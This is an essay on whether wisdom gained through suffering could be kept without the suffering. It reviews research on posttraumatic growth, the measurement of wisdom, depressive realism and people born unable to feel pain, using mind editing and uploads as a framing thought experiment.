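# Can the wisdom gained through suffering be kept without the suffering?

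## What it would mean to separate wisdom from suffering

Many people who have lived through bereavement, illness or other hardship say it made them wiser. Philosophers have long asked whether the suffering itself produces the wisdom, and psychologists have taken up the question more recently. The question would become practical if people could edit minds, because somebody would have to decide which painful experiences to keep, soften or remove.

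Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer of Facebook, expressed the common view in 2015, after her husband, David Goldberg, died suddenly at 47 while the family was on holiday in Mexico. Thirty days after his death, she wrote that she was "thirty years sadder" and felt "thirty years wiser", in a message quoted in CBS News' *Sheryl Sandberg reflects on loss of husband David Goldberg*. She had learned how fragile everything can feel, how much help she needed and how to ask for it. She had also begun to notice widows who face money trouble as well as grief, with nobody to help them.

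Now imagine that a doctor offers a widow in her position the lessons without the month of grief. The widow would know how much she depends on other people, notice the women whom others had left to struggle, and value each day more. Some people would accept the offer at once, while others would suspect that the lessons were fake, though they might find it hard to say what was missing.

This suspicion is old. In Aeschylus's tragedy *Agamemnon* (458 BC), the chorus credits Zeus with the law of *pathei mathos*, or learning through suffering, by which wisdom comes even to people who don't want it. Robert F. Kennedy used a version of the passage when he spoke about the death of Martin Luther King, as the classics website Sententiae Antiquae notes in *The Painful Journey to Understanding (Aeschylus)* (2016). In *Why Suffering Is Essential to Wisdom*, the philosopher Michael Brady (2019) finds the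 same idea in Buddhist legend and in Nietzsche, and defends it. People once defended physical pain too. After anaesthesia arrived in the mid-19th century, Zurich outlawed it, and Charles Meigs, an American professor of obstetrics, praised labour pains as a healthy sign of the life force, as Power recounts in *The End of Suffering* (2006). The best-known modern version of the worry is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens take a drug called soma against gloom and lead flat lives. Writers who considered the question for redesigned minds have disagreed. David Pearce proposed replacing all suffering with degrees of well-being, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that even jealousy and sadness have functions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed removing only intolerable pain. All of these choices would be available for uploaded minds, which somebody could edit and copy.

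### The terms

An engineered mind is one whose emotional life somebody partly chose. It may be a modified human, a person whose emotional range has been changed by genes, drugs or implants, or an upload, a detailed copy of a particular human brain, running on a computer. No uploads exist, but modified humans in a weak sense are common, since anyone taking a drug that dulls anxiety has altered what they can feel.

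Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Grief and nausea have negative valence, relief has positive valence, and an experience at hedonic zero feels neither good nor bad. A person's hedonic baseline is the level of mood she tends to return to after good or bad events. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, collected what researchers think valence contributes to a mind. In their view, it moves a creature to act and puts unlike experiences on one scale, so that an animal will accept one bad state to escape a worse one. It also makes the creature want the experience itself to stop, as well as the injury behind it. Campero's example is that injured fish will dose themselves with painkillers. Finally, valence comes with a sense that the experience is one's own. Anyone who removes bad feelings from a mind has to ask which of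 these contributions the mind still needs, and what else could supply them.

Unpleasantness is narrower. It is the part of a pain that feels bad, as distinct from where it is, how strong it is and whether it burns or throbs. Suffering is strongly unpleasant experience that the person wants to end and cannot end just by wanting to. This is close to Brady's view, which he sums up in *Precis of Suffering and Virtue* (2021) as "unpleasantness that we mind". In his full account, in *Response to Commentators on Suffering and Virtue* (2021), an experience is unpleasant when a person has a sensation and wants it gone, and it becomes suffering when she also wants that unpleasant experience gone. Christian Miller objected that a faint itch on the leg would then count as suffering. Brady answered that wanting the sensation gone may be enough to explain why the person scratches, so the itch need not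 involve suffering. The definition used here excludes the itch more simply, because it requires the experience to be strongly unpleasant. Intolerable suffering is so strong or lasts so long that it overwhelms or damages the person, whatever else it brings.

Some philosophers also count damage that a person never feels as suffering. Brady argues against this view in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*. The doctor's offer makes most sense if Brady is right, since otherwise a change in how the widow feels could leave her suffering unchanged.

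### How psychologists measure wisdom

Most psychologists would broadly agree that wisdom is good judgement about how to live, including humility about what one knows, regard for other viewpoints and concern for others. They disagree about how to measure it, and whether hardship appears to make people wiser depends a good deal on the measure used.

One way to measure wisdom is to ask people about themselves. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) reviews the main questionnaires. On the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, a person rates 39 statements, including "Ignorance is bliss", where agreement lowers the score. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale has 40, such as "I can chuckle at personal embarrassments". These scales are cheap to run, but a wise person may mark herself down for blind spots that a foolish person wouldn't notice in himself.

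Other researchers give people a problem and have trained raters score their responses. *Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017) describes a problem that Grossmann's group took from a newspaper advice column. A woman named Dawn has ordered an expensive headstone for her parents without consulting her two brothers, and now wants them to pay their share. An interviewer asks the participant what will happen next, why, and what the family should do. Raters then look for whether the participant recognizes the limits of their knowledge, considers wider perspectives, understands that relationships change, and seeks a compromise. Participants can't raise their scores just by thinking well of themselves. But Dawn's family are strangers to the participants, and people reason better about other people's troubles than about their own. In experiments by Grossmann and Ethan Kross, participants reasoned more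 wisely when they imagined a close friend being betrayed than when they imagined the same betrayal happening to them.

The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale is a compromise between these methods. Respondents recall a specific event and report how they thought about it, for instance whether they saw several ways it could unfold. *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* explains that this leaves less room for respondents to describe themselves in flattering generalities. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports that scores two years apart correlate at .48, and that scores correlate at only .19 to .39 with other measures of wisdom.

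That poor agreement is typical. Glück and Weststrate put most correlations between wisdom measures at .30 or below, so one score accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in another. Using the same method does not help much, since the Three-Dimensional and Self-Assessed scales, both questionnaires, correlate at .26. Depending on the measure, researchers have found that wisdom rises with age, falls, peaks in midlife, dips in midlife, or is unrelated to age. Glück and Weststrate still think that everyone is studying the same thing. When raters scored the same interviews about hard times in people's lives by four different definitions of wisdom, the ratings correlated at .70 to .80. Part of that agreement may come from raters favoring people who tell a good story, but it suggests that the definitions agree more closely than the tests do.

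Some of these problems bear directly on claims about hardship. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale treats critical life experience as one of five parts of wisdom, and one of its statements is "I have had to make many important life decisions". A person with a hard life will tend to score higher on that part whether or not she learned anything. Self-reports also tend to agree with other self-reports. In *Wisdom and value orientations*, two of three wisdom questionnaires had five or six significant correlations with people's stated values, while three rated measures had only one in total. So somebody who says that grief improved her will probably also describe herself as wise, but the match is weak evidence that grief made her wiser. Sandberg's remark is an example of perceived growth, the improvement that people later credit to a hard event. Measured growth, a much more demanding standard, is the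 improvement that researchers find when they test the same people before and after an event.

### Causal, epistemic and constitutive links

Suppose that the widow really is wiser. The doctor's offer still comes out differently according to how her wisdom depends on her grief.

If suffering causes wisdom, roughly as exercise causes fitness, something else might cause it too. Much of Brady's case for suffering rests on causal mechanisms. Bad feelings keep a person's attention on their cause until the person understands it better. Bad events also call for explanation in a way that good ones do not, so people work them into the story of their lives, and Weststrate and Glück found in three studies that this kind of searching reflection is associated with greater wisdom. This evidence supports the claim that suffering prompts more reflection than pleasure does in people as they now are, which is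 weaker than Brady's conclusion that suffering is necessary. He suggests that people avoid dwelling on good fortune because thinking about it spoils it. For example, someone who met the love of his life by chance in a pub would rather not think about what would have happened if he had arrived ten minutes later. This avoidance looks like a habit that a teacher or an engineer could change.

There is some evidence that substitutes for suffering work. Besides the betrayal experiments, Glück and Weststrate cite a study in which Americans reasoned more wisely about US politics, without having to suffer, when they took the viewpoint of an Icelander. But the effect concerns one problem on one occasion, which is much less than thirty years' worth of wisdom. If the link between suffering and wisdom is causal, the widow can reasonably accept the offer, provided the doctor has a substitute that lasts.

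An epistemic link is harder to bypass. It means that only someone who has suffered can know some things, such as what agony is like. Brady takes a version of this from the philosopher Mark Johnston, who holds that people must be affected by the horrific to know it. The widow may notice other widows because she knows from her own grief what they face, which a lecture on bereavement would not have taught her. An implanted memory might. If only the trace that grief leaves in a mind matters, the doctor could in principle supply that trace. But this might not spare her the suffering, because a memory faithful enough to teach her what grief is like would probably hurt to recall. Either another person would have had to grieve to provide the memory, or the doctor would have had to make it up and could check it only against someone who had grieved. And unless she knew that the memory was not her own,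 it would give her a false belief about her past.

If the link is constitutive, feeling bad is part of the valuable state itself. On this view, a widow who calmly believes that she has lost something precious, and feels nothing, has not grieved at all. Producing the grief by some other cause would not avoid the pain, because whatever produced the grief would also produce the pain. An implanted memory would not help either, because remembering an old grief is different from grieving for her husband now.

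Brady defends a constitutive claim about pain and remorse for two reasons. He thinks such feelings can be fitting responses to bad things, and that they "outperform feasible competitors" at making people notice what is wrong and act on it. The second reason may not apply to an engineered mind, because alternatives that are not feasible for humans may be feasible for it. Brady himself limits his conclusion to "creatures like us" and accepts that much suffering has no value at all. The first reason does not depend on what alternatives are available, so anyone it convinces will think a painless replacement for remorse defective however well it works. Someone who cares only about the apologies and repairs that remorse brings about has no reason to object to such a replacement.

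The answer may differ for different parts of wisdom. Brady agreed, when Miller pressed the point, that wisdom may be several separate traits, among them compassion, reflectiveness and intellectual humility. In *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?*, McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson (2025) found ten distinct components of practical wisdom in British and American samples, rather than the four in the traditional Aristotelian model. Many other experiences might have taught the widow to ask for help, but her knowledge of what other widows go through depends on having grieved.

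### Four points of intervention

The doctor's offer is also vague about what would happen to the husband, and when the treatment would take place.

The simplest intervention is to prevent the event, so that the widow's husband lives. Hardly anyone would turn that down for the sake of the lesson. The choice is harder for a designer who sets the conditions of a whole life, because she would have to decide whether to prevent every serious loss in it, and a person who never had such a loss might miss more than one lesson.

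Somebody could instead remove the unpleasantness during the event. The widow would know that her husband had died but would not feel bad, so if grief has to hurt, she would not be grieving. She may also learn less from the loss if unpleasantness is what keeps her attention on it, unless something else does.

Weakening the memory afterwards lets her grieve first, and she might keep whatever she has already worked out. But Brady points out that people often experience suffering as meaningless at the time and see meaning in it only later, when they re-evaluate their circumstances. So a treatment in the first month could cut that process short, while the same treatment ten years later would not. Her knowledge of how grief feels might fade with the memory in either case.

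The most ambitious intervention would give her the lessons of her husband's death while he is still alive. If the link is causal, nothing in principle prevents this. If it is epistemic, the doctor needs the implanted memory, with all its difficulties. If it is constitutive, the intervention would go wrong, because she would be grieving for a man who is still alive.

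## Does hardship make people wiser?

The doctor's offer assumes that grief made the widow wiser. She believes it did, and many people in her position would agree. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) cites a review in which 58% to 83% of participants reported growing after a traumatic event. Psychologists call this posttraumatic growth. Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun introduced the idea in 1996 along with a questionnaire to measure it, and most later research relies on that questionnaire.

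### Asking people how much they have grown

The Posttraumatic Growth Inventory lists 21 statements, such as "I have more compassion for others" and "I developed new interests". A person rates how much each change happened to her as a result of her crisis, from zero (not at all) to five (to a very great degree), so totals run from 0 to 105. The statements cover relations with other people, new possibilities, personal strength, spiritual change and appreciation of life. Sandberg's message about her husband's death would probably earn points in several of these areas.

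People answer the inventory fairly consistently. *Psychological distress in victims of intimate partner violence*, whose participants rated how an abusive relationship had changed them, reports a correlation of .71 between scores two months apart. But consistent answers can still be wrong. The lowest possible answer is that nothing changed, so people can't report that a crisis made them colder or more fearful.

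The statements are also hard to answer accurately. To rate "I have more compassion for others", the widow has to compare how compassionate she is now with how compassionate she remembers being before her husband died. Then she has to work out how much of the difference came from his death rather than from other events in the meantime. Mangelsdorf and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone can do all this well, particularly when researchers ask years later. People also tend to believe that they improve over time, whatever happens to them, so a widow can easily credit her grief for an improvement she would have seen in herself anyway.

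To measure growth, researchers ask a woman to describe herself as she is now and again later, then calculate the change so that she doesn't have to estimate it. But they need to have tested her before anything went wrong, and nobody knows in advance whose husband will die. Researchers can get around this by testing many people and waiting.

### Students tested before and after a trauma

Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009), in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, gave undergraduates the same questionnaires twice, two months apart. In between, 122 of the students went through a traumatic event. The questionnaires covered the same areas as the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory but did not ask about change. One of them reworded the inventory's statements to describe the past two weeks. After the event, the 122 students also filled in the ordinary inventory,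 so the researchers could compare how much growth each student reported with how much their answers to the repeated questionnaires had changed.

Students' perceived growth was generally unrelated to their measured growth. Perceived growth was associated with increased distress, while measured growth was associated with decreased distress. So a student who thought the trauma had improved her was, if anything, more likely to be feeling worse than before it. She was also more likely to cope with trouble by looking for a more positive way to see it.

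Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, closely replicated this study over one semester. They report that in the original study, the inventory correlated at .22 with change on its reworded version, which means one explains about 5% of the variation in the other. In their own study, 64 students had a trauma during the semester, such as a road accident, a natural disaster or an unwanted sexual experience. On average, these students claimed 38 points of growth out of 105, but their scores on the reworded version fell by about 5 points over the same months. The correlation between perceived and measured growth was -.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero in a group this small.

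Boals and colleagues also asked students at the end of the semester to describe how they had been at the start. These recollections correlated at .59 with what the same students had written at the time, so after only three months memory accounted for about a third of the variation. The students still had a reasonable sense of whether they had gone up or down. The change they remembered correlated at .67 with measured change, although part of that agreement is automatic because both figures are calculated from the same end-of-semester answers. The agreement disappeared when students were asked how much they had changed because of the trauma. People may notice roughly how they are changing but misjudge what a crisis contributed.

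Boals and colleagues suspect that people imagine growth as a way of coping. In their study, people who perceived more growth also tended to report more avoidance, such as refusing to believe that the event had happened, and more symptoms of posttraumatic stress. The researchers point out that the belief might still help. Someone in great distress might feel slightly better after persuading herself that she has gained from the experience, but still be more distressed than people who never needed the consolation. Studies would then find perceived growth and distress together even though the belief was helping. But even if it helps, a belief that people adopt for comfort is poor evidence that suffering made them better.

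Both studies followed students over short intervals, so defenders of growth can question how widely the results apply. But Boals and colleagues cite five other studies that compared the inventory with change over time and found no relation, including studies of cancer survivors and people with spinal cord injuries. They also cite one important exception, a study of pupils moving to high school. The doubt about self-reported growth also applies in other cases where people judge their own growth by looking back, as they do after difficult experiences on psychedelic drugs.

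### Growth after good events

These studies show that perceived growth is a poor indicator of measured growth, but they don't establish whether measured growth happens or whether it requires something painful. To address both questions, Mangelsdorf and colleagues searched more than 200,000 records for studies that had tested the same people more than once in connection with a major life event, and excluded any that relied only on perceived growth. That left 122 studies, with 154 samples and 98,436 people.

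About half of the studies had tested people before the event. The rest began afterwards, so they can show that people improved but not that they ended up better than they were before it. Mangelsdorf and colleagues illustrate the difference with a father whose only child dies of leukaemia. He withdraws from his partner and friends, and after a time of grieving he slowly repairs those relationships. If they return to what they were before his child fell ill, he has recovered, but he has grown only if they become better. A study that first tested him in the worst month would find a large improvement in either case.

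In the studies that had also tested people earlier, people later had higher self-esteem, better relationships and a greater sense of mastery, roughly the feeling that one can manage one's life and surroundings. Meaning in life and spirituality did not rise, though people often expect suffering to teach them most about those. The gains also followed good events such as marriage, graduation and starting a job. Self-esteem rose about as much after good events as after bad ones, and mastery rose more after good ones.

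This is a problem for the view that growth requires suffering, since a graduation and a heart attack may both be disruptive, but only the heart attack is painful. Mangelsdorf and colleagues mention a proposal by Damian and Roberts that any sufficiently unusual experience, pleasant or not, can break a person's habits of thought. They also describe a study by Hutteman and colleagues in which high school exchange students gained more self-esteem than classmates who stayed home. The students who choose an exchange may differ from those who don't. An exchange year can also be lonely, but few people would call it a tragedy. If growth comes from disruption, and suffering only accompanies the disruption, the widow's doctor could look for a disruption that does not hurt.

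The studies with control groups support a more deflating explanation, which is that people change over the years whether or not anything dramatic happens to them. A rise after an event therefore means little until it is compared with the rise in people who didn't experience the event. Størksen and colleagues, whose study is part of the meta-analysis, followed teenagers whose parents had divorced. The boys' self-esteem rose by 0.17 standard deviations, which alone would look like growth, but it rose by 0.27 among boys whose parents stayed together. The difference was larger for girls, whose self-esteem rose by 0.05 if their parents had divorced and by 0.43 if their parents stayed together.

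Only 25 of the 122 studies had a control group. In those 25, the average difference between people who had the event and people who did not was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, for good and bad events alike. Of the 30 comparisons that came with a significance test, 23 were not significant. Good and bad events may look equally beneficial because neither has much effect. That would weaken both the case for suffering and the case for replacing it with good events such as weddings and exchange years.

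These comparisons are imperfect. People in a control group have their own divorces and illnesses, which researchers mostly did not record, and only seven studies matched the groups carefully. One result does favor suffering. In the controlled studies of relationships, people generally gained more than the control group after bad events, and less after good ones. Mangelsdorf and colleagues accept that suffering might matter more than happiness for relationships, though they want to see a wider range of good events before concluding that it does. That conclusion would fit Sandberg's remarks about learning to ask for help. Even then, the pain itself may not be the cause. Friends are more likely to bring meals to a widow than to a bride, and being helped could be what brings people closer.

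The largest gap for the widow is that Mangelsdorf and colleagues did not examine wisdom. They did examine self-esteem and mastery, but a person can have plenty of both without being wise. They also found no eligible studies of appreciation of life, which is one of the lessons she most wants to keep.

### Wisdom over a year of troubles

In *None the wiser*, Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues (2021) did measure wisdom, following 499 people for a year. Every three months, each participant recalled their most significant recent bad experience, described it and reflected on it, then reported how far their own reasoning had shown the features that raters look for in answers to the problem of Dawn's headstone. Raters sorted the events into seven types, including social conflicts, economic hardship, health problems and major trauma.

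Wise reasoning hardly improved over the year, and there was some evidence that it got worse for health problems. That is plausible, since illness is tiring and frightening and turns people's attention to themselves. *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022), which draws on an interview with Anna Dorfman, reports that the researchers found no growth in wisdom for any type of adversity.

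The way people reflected did make some difference. A self-immersed person relives the event and concentrates on how it felt, while a self-distanced person steps back and watches it more as an onlooker would. Wise reasoning declined over the year among people who thought about social conflicts in the immersed way. It stayed about the same among those who kept some distance, which was the most favorable result in the study. These results count against a simple version of the view that pain teaches, since on that view the people who relived their pain most closely should have learned the most.

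As Dorfman acknowledged in the interview, the study is seriously limited because she and her colleagues did not measure how wise people were before their troubles began. If a bereavement made someone wiser within the first few weeks, she would have entered the study already improved, and her scores could have stayed flat over the following year even though she had grown a great deal. Every participant also described a bad event each time, so the researchers could not compare them with people who were having a good year. Because the researchers combined several features into one measure of wise reasoning, a gain in humility could in principle have hidden a loss in willingness to compromise. Research on wisdom often assumes that its features reflect one underlying trait, but in *Wisdom Reconsidered*, Smith, Dorfman and colleagues describe that assumption as largely untested.

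Santos and Grossmann studied a national sample of Americans whom researchers surveyed three times over 20 years. They looked at attitudes related to wisdom, such as humility about one's knowledge and open-minded reflection on difficult situations. People whose attitudes became broader were later more satisfied with life and had a better balance of good to bad feelings, but earlier well-being did not predict later attitudes. If unhappiness generally made people wiser, low well-being should have predicted broader attitudes later. However, the survey covered ordinary ups and downs in a whole population, so it could easily miss what happens to the few people who suffer something terrible.

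### Exploring a hard event or making peace with it

The most direct evidence connecting wisdom with hardship comes from how people talk about their worst experiences. Nic Weststrate and Judith Glück, whose work Brady uses in his defence of suffering, compared two kinds of reflection in people's accounts of difficult events. *More on the MORE Life Experience Model* (2018) gives an example of each. In exploratory processing, a person tries to understand what happened and learn from it. One parent, whose son was born with severe mental disabilities, called him "my greatest teacher" and spoke of still learning from him. In redemptive processing, a person reinterprets a bad experience as a good one and treats the matter as settled. The paper's example is a cancer survivor who spoke of having a very positive attitude.

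Weststrate and Glück found that wisdom correlated with exploratory processing (working out what a difficult experience meant) but not with redemptive processing (making peace with the experience by deciding that it was good for you), which correlated with well-being. People who do either could score high on the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, so a high score may not indicate greater wisdom.

The correlation between wisdom and exploratory processing of difficult events could arise even if working through pain does not make people wise. People who were already wise may tend to explore whatever happens to them, including their misfortunes. A third trait, such as curiosity or a gift for telling complicated stories, could also produce both the searching account and the high wisdom score. Even if exploratory processing does produce wisdom, the pain might contribute only a subject to think about.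 Everyone in the comparison described a difficult event, and they differed in how they thought about it, so the comparison cannot show how wise they would have become by thinking just as hard about something pleasant.

To show that pain itself makes people wiser, researchers would need to compare people who reflect in the same way on events that hurt to different degrees. They can't arrange that for bereavement, but they can change how people reflect without changing their troubles. *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that did this with 555 adults. Some participants kept a diary in which they wrote about themselves in the third person, so a woman called Maria would write that Maria felt hurt. Others wrote in the first person or got no instruction about pronouns. The researchers concluded that third-person writing efficiently fosters wise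 reasoning about social conflicts.

Participants in all the groups had troubles to write about, so trouble alone cannot explain why one group did better. The experiments suggest that the widow's doctor should pay attention to how she thinks about her husband's death as well as to how much it hurts. They don't show that people could learn as much without troubles.

Pain may even get in the way of this kind of thinking. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, Glück says that so many people prefer the redemptive kind of reflection because exploring "can hurt". She gives the example of a quarrel with her teenage daughter. To learn from it, she has to consider how she made it worse and whether her hopes for her daughter distort the way she sees her. That threatens her belief that she is a good mother, and it would be easier to blame puberty. On this account, becoming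 wiser is unpleasant, which puts many people off. If a designer made it less unpleasant, more people might examine themselves honestly.

Brady argues that bad feelings keep attention on their cause, which predicts the opposite. Both could be true of the same quarrel. Feeling bad may make a mother go over it again at midnight, but may also make her stop as soon as she reaches her own part in it. If so, it might be best for an engineered mind to feel enough unpleasantness to start reflecting but not enough to stop early, unless curiosity could start the reflection just as well.

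### Whether sad people judge more accurately

Another argument for keeping bad feelings is that they correct a bias. According to this argument, most people are a little too optimistic about themselves, and sadness removes that optimism. Wisdom includes humility about what one knows and can do, so a person who never felt low would then lack part of it.

The classic evidence is an experiment that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. College students pressed a button, or refrained from pressing it, and saw whether a light came on. They then estimated how much control they had over the light. Depressed students judged their control fairly accurately, while students who were not depressed overestimated theirs. The idea became known as depressive realism and spread well beyond psychology.

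In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) retested depressive realism, the theory that depressed people judge their control over events more realistically. They used methods developed in the decades since the original research and could not replicate the effect. Don Moore thinks people believe the theory because it is appealing, but "the evidence just isn't there to sustain it", according to his statement in The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn't mean you're more realistic*. He still argues, in Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, that people need to know how much control they have over their health, careers and friendships if they want to choose well.

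Even if the original result had held up, it would have been a weak reason to keep suffering. Alloy and Abramson compared students who were already depressed with students who were not, so they could not tell whether depression improved judgement or accurate people were more likely to become depressed. Judging the effect of pressing a button is also very different from judging a marriage. And an engineer who wanted to correct a bias towards optimism could try to do so directly, without keeping people miserable.

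### What defenders of growth can reply

The most obvious reply is that growth may take months or years, and Boals and colleagues list their short interval among the limits of their study. The meta-analysis by Mangelsdorf and colleagues gives this reply some support. Its fitted curves imply that relationships regain their old level roughly nine months after a serious illness or accident, and self-esteem after well over a year. By these estimates, students tested after two months would still have been below where they began, with any growth yet to come. Similarly, nearly all the studies that followed young people for less than six months found a decline, while the longer ones found gains. Kim and Cicchetti found that maltreated children had worse social behavior than other children four years on, but improved more than those children over the following two years.

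However, those children may have been catching up. Kim and Cicchetti first tested them after the maltreatment, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. Studies of meaning and spirituality found no reliable rise, even over periods of up to ten years. The idea that growth takes time also doesn't explain why people already report it two months after an event, when the tests find none.

Another reply draws on Calhoun and Tedeschi, who hold that only "seismic" events, which shake a person's core beliefs, can produce growth. A minor car accident may meet the official definition of trauma without changing any of a student's beliefs. This is a fair criticism of studies of students, and it comes with an account of how suffering might help. In Park and Folkman's model, as Mangelsdorf and colleagues describe it, a person feels distress when an event conflicts with her beliefs about the world,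 and the distress drives her to revise either her understanding of the event or those beliefs. For example, a widow who had assumed that good people are safe can no longer believe it, and she suffers until she forms a different belief.

In this model, distress matters because it keeps people revising their core beliefs, so anything else that kept them revising would work as well. The emphasis on core beliefs also makes pain less central, because a religious conversion, a first child or a year in a very different country can shake those beliefs too. The claim that distress has a special role would need evidence that people who revise their beliefs under distress end up with wiser ones than people who revise them out of wonder or curiosity. The studies of good and bad events offer little sign of a general advantage for distress, but they did not measure wisdom, so the claim could still be right.

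The best reply is that hardship may make only some people wiser. According to *More on the MORE Life Experience Model*, hard experiences are catalysts for wisdom, but few people become wise, and much depends on psychological resources such as the habit of reflecting. Many people end up satisfied with life instead, and some end up bitter or depressed. If that is right, a study of 499 people could find no average gain even if a few of them had learned a great deal. The widow could be one of the few people who become wiser through hardship.

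This reply is compatible with the evidence so far, but it is weaker than the old saying that people learn through suffering. It implies that hardship alone is not enough, and the reflective few might have learned as much from a happier upheaval. Researchers could find out by measuring the wisdom of reflective people before and after both kinds of event.

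## People born unable to feel pain

Everyone in the studies of hardship had presumably felt pain before the research began, so we can't learn from those studies how much someone who had never felt it would understand. The closest cases are people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition that leaves them unable to feel bodily pain from birth. They can still grieve and feel lonely, but they have missed one of the most common kinds of suffering. If some knowledge comes only from suffering, they should lack part of it.

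### The genes and the injuries

The first published case dates from 1932 and concerned a person who apparently felt no pain except headache, according to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*. Geneticists have since traced the condition to several genes. In 2006, Geoffrey Woods and his team at Cambridge found mutations in the gene SCN9A in six people from northern Pakistan who could not feel pain, according to *Abstractions* (2006), a column in *Nature*. SCN9A contains the instructions for Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells and helps them start and pass on pain signals. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* (Rodríguez-Blanque, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) describes other genetic causes. Mutations in NTRK1 cause pain-sensing nerve cells to die during development, and mutations in PRDM12 stop them from developing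 properly. Some mutations in SCN11A make a different sodium channel overactive, which leaves the cells unable to fire normally.

People with NTRK1 mutations also can't sweat, often run fevers, and sometimes have intellectual disabilities. If one of them struggled to understand other people, the missing pain might not be the reason. SCN9A mutations allow a cleaner comparison, because people who lack Nav1.7, the sodium channel this gene encodes, are apparently normal apart from having no sense of smell, according to Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*.

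People born unable to feel pain still get badly hurt. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl with SCN9A mutations who injured her fingers by biting them while teething at six months and showed no distress. She later bit her tongue until it ulcerated and scraped her feet raw while learning to walk. At four she broke a bone in her foot. Because she was not in pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed the foot. In *Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment*, Yu, Tu and colleagues (2020) followed a child who came to their clinic with five painless leg fractures in two years.

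According to *Sodium channels Nav1.7, Nav1.8 and pain*, all people born without Nav1.7 have Charcot joints, which are joints severely damaged by repeated injury, by their teens. Rodríguez-Blanque and colleagues say that life expectancy is generally reduced, but most of the articles they reviewed describe single patients, which isn't enough to calculate a death rate. Even a death rate for the whole condition wouldn't show how much of the danger comes from not feeling pain, since fevers may account for some of the danger to people who also can't sweat.

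### Learning to be careful

The British girl had stopped biting her fingers by the age of five because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. She also gets upset when she sees blood. So she has at least two substitutes for pain, a rule she understands and a visible sign that something is wrong. Parents and nurses can add others, such as splints and checks for injuries the child has not noticed. Rodríguez-Blanque and colleagues mention a device, designed in 2019, that warns the wearer about extreme temperatures, but they found no later research on it. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024) write in a case study, also called *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, that careful medical attention can lengthen patients' lives.

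These substitutes work best against dangers people can see and name. A child can learn not to bite her fingers, but no parent can tell her to shift her weight every time an ankle is under strain, which most people do without thinking because the ankle starts to ache. Rodríguez-Blanque and colleagues cite a case in which doctors blamed fractures on the loss of protective muscle contractions, which normally guard a limb before a person decides to act. The ruined joints suggest that advice cannot fully replace these automatic responses.

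Being unable to feel pain is a serious loss of protection. Better engineering might restore that protection, but a loss of understanding would be harder to make up for.

### Judging other people's pain

In Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, a man born unable to feel pain becomes a brilliant surgeon with no feeling for his patients. The connection is plausible, since many neuroscientists have thought that people understand another person's pain partly by simulating it with the brain systems that produce their own. On this view, someone who couldn't feel pain would be unable to simulate it.

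Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested this idea on people with congenital insensitivity to pain. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) describes the tests and gives the number of patients as twelve. The patients did not wince or pull away when the researchers pricked or pinched them, or touched them with objects at 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. They and a larger comparison group then judged pain in three ways.

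In the first test, participants read descriptions of events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt. The patients' ratings of how much these events would hurt other people did not differ from the comparison group's. The patients also had no trouble with the second test, in which they judged pain from people's faces.

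The third test used video clips of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a woman falling forward on a treadmill. Participants could not see the victims' faces or hear them cry out. Here the patients gave significantly lower ratings than the comparison group and found the clips less upsetting, and their ratings varied more. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy (the tendency to share other people's feelings) gave higher ratings, but the comparison group showed no such relation.

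Most people seem to need no special sympathy to see that a fall on the back hurts, perhaps because they remember falling. The patients had to work this out some other way, and the more empathic ones judged it more accurately. As a group, they were no less empathic than other people, despite never having felt bodily pain. But the correlation between empathy and accuracy comes from only twelve patients, so it could easily be too large or too small, and it doesn't establish that empathy improved their judgements. Patients who had spent more time around injured people might have become both more sympathetic and better informed about pain.

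People can also pass the verbal test by relying on what they have heard about pain. Anyone who has listened to adults talk about dentists knows that drilling without a painkiller belongs near the top of the scale, just as a person who has never seen colours can learn that tomatoes are red. The clips test understanding better because nobody had told the participants the answers.

Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron then scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people who were watching injuries and pained faces. They expected the patients to show less activity in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that many researchers thought resonated automatically with other people's pain (ShockMD, *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research*, 2009). Both regions responded in both groups (Jarrett, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*,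 2009). Danziger said of the difference he had expected, "We saw the contrary" (Science News, *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*).

So activity in these regions need not be a copy of the observer's own bodily pain. Danziger's team suggested that it reflects how emotionally disturbing the scene is. In the healthy group, but not among the patients, people whose insula and mid-cingulate cortex were more active also showed more bodily arousal. Among the patients, but not in the healthy group, higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline brain regions that people use to take another person's perspective, including parts of the prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex. Danziger described empathy as "far from automatic" for the patients.

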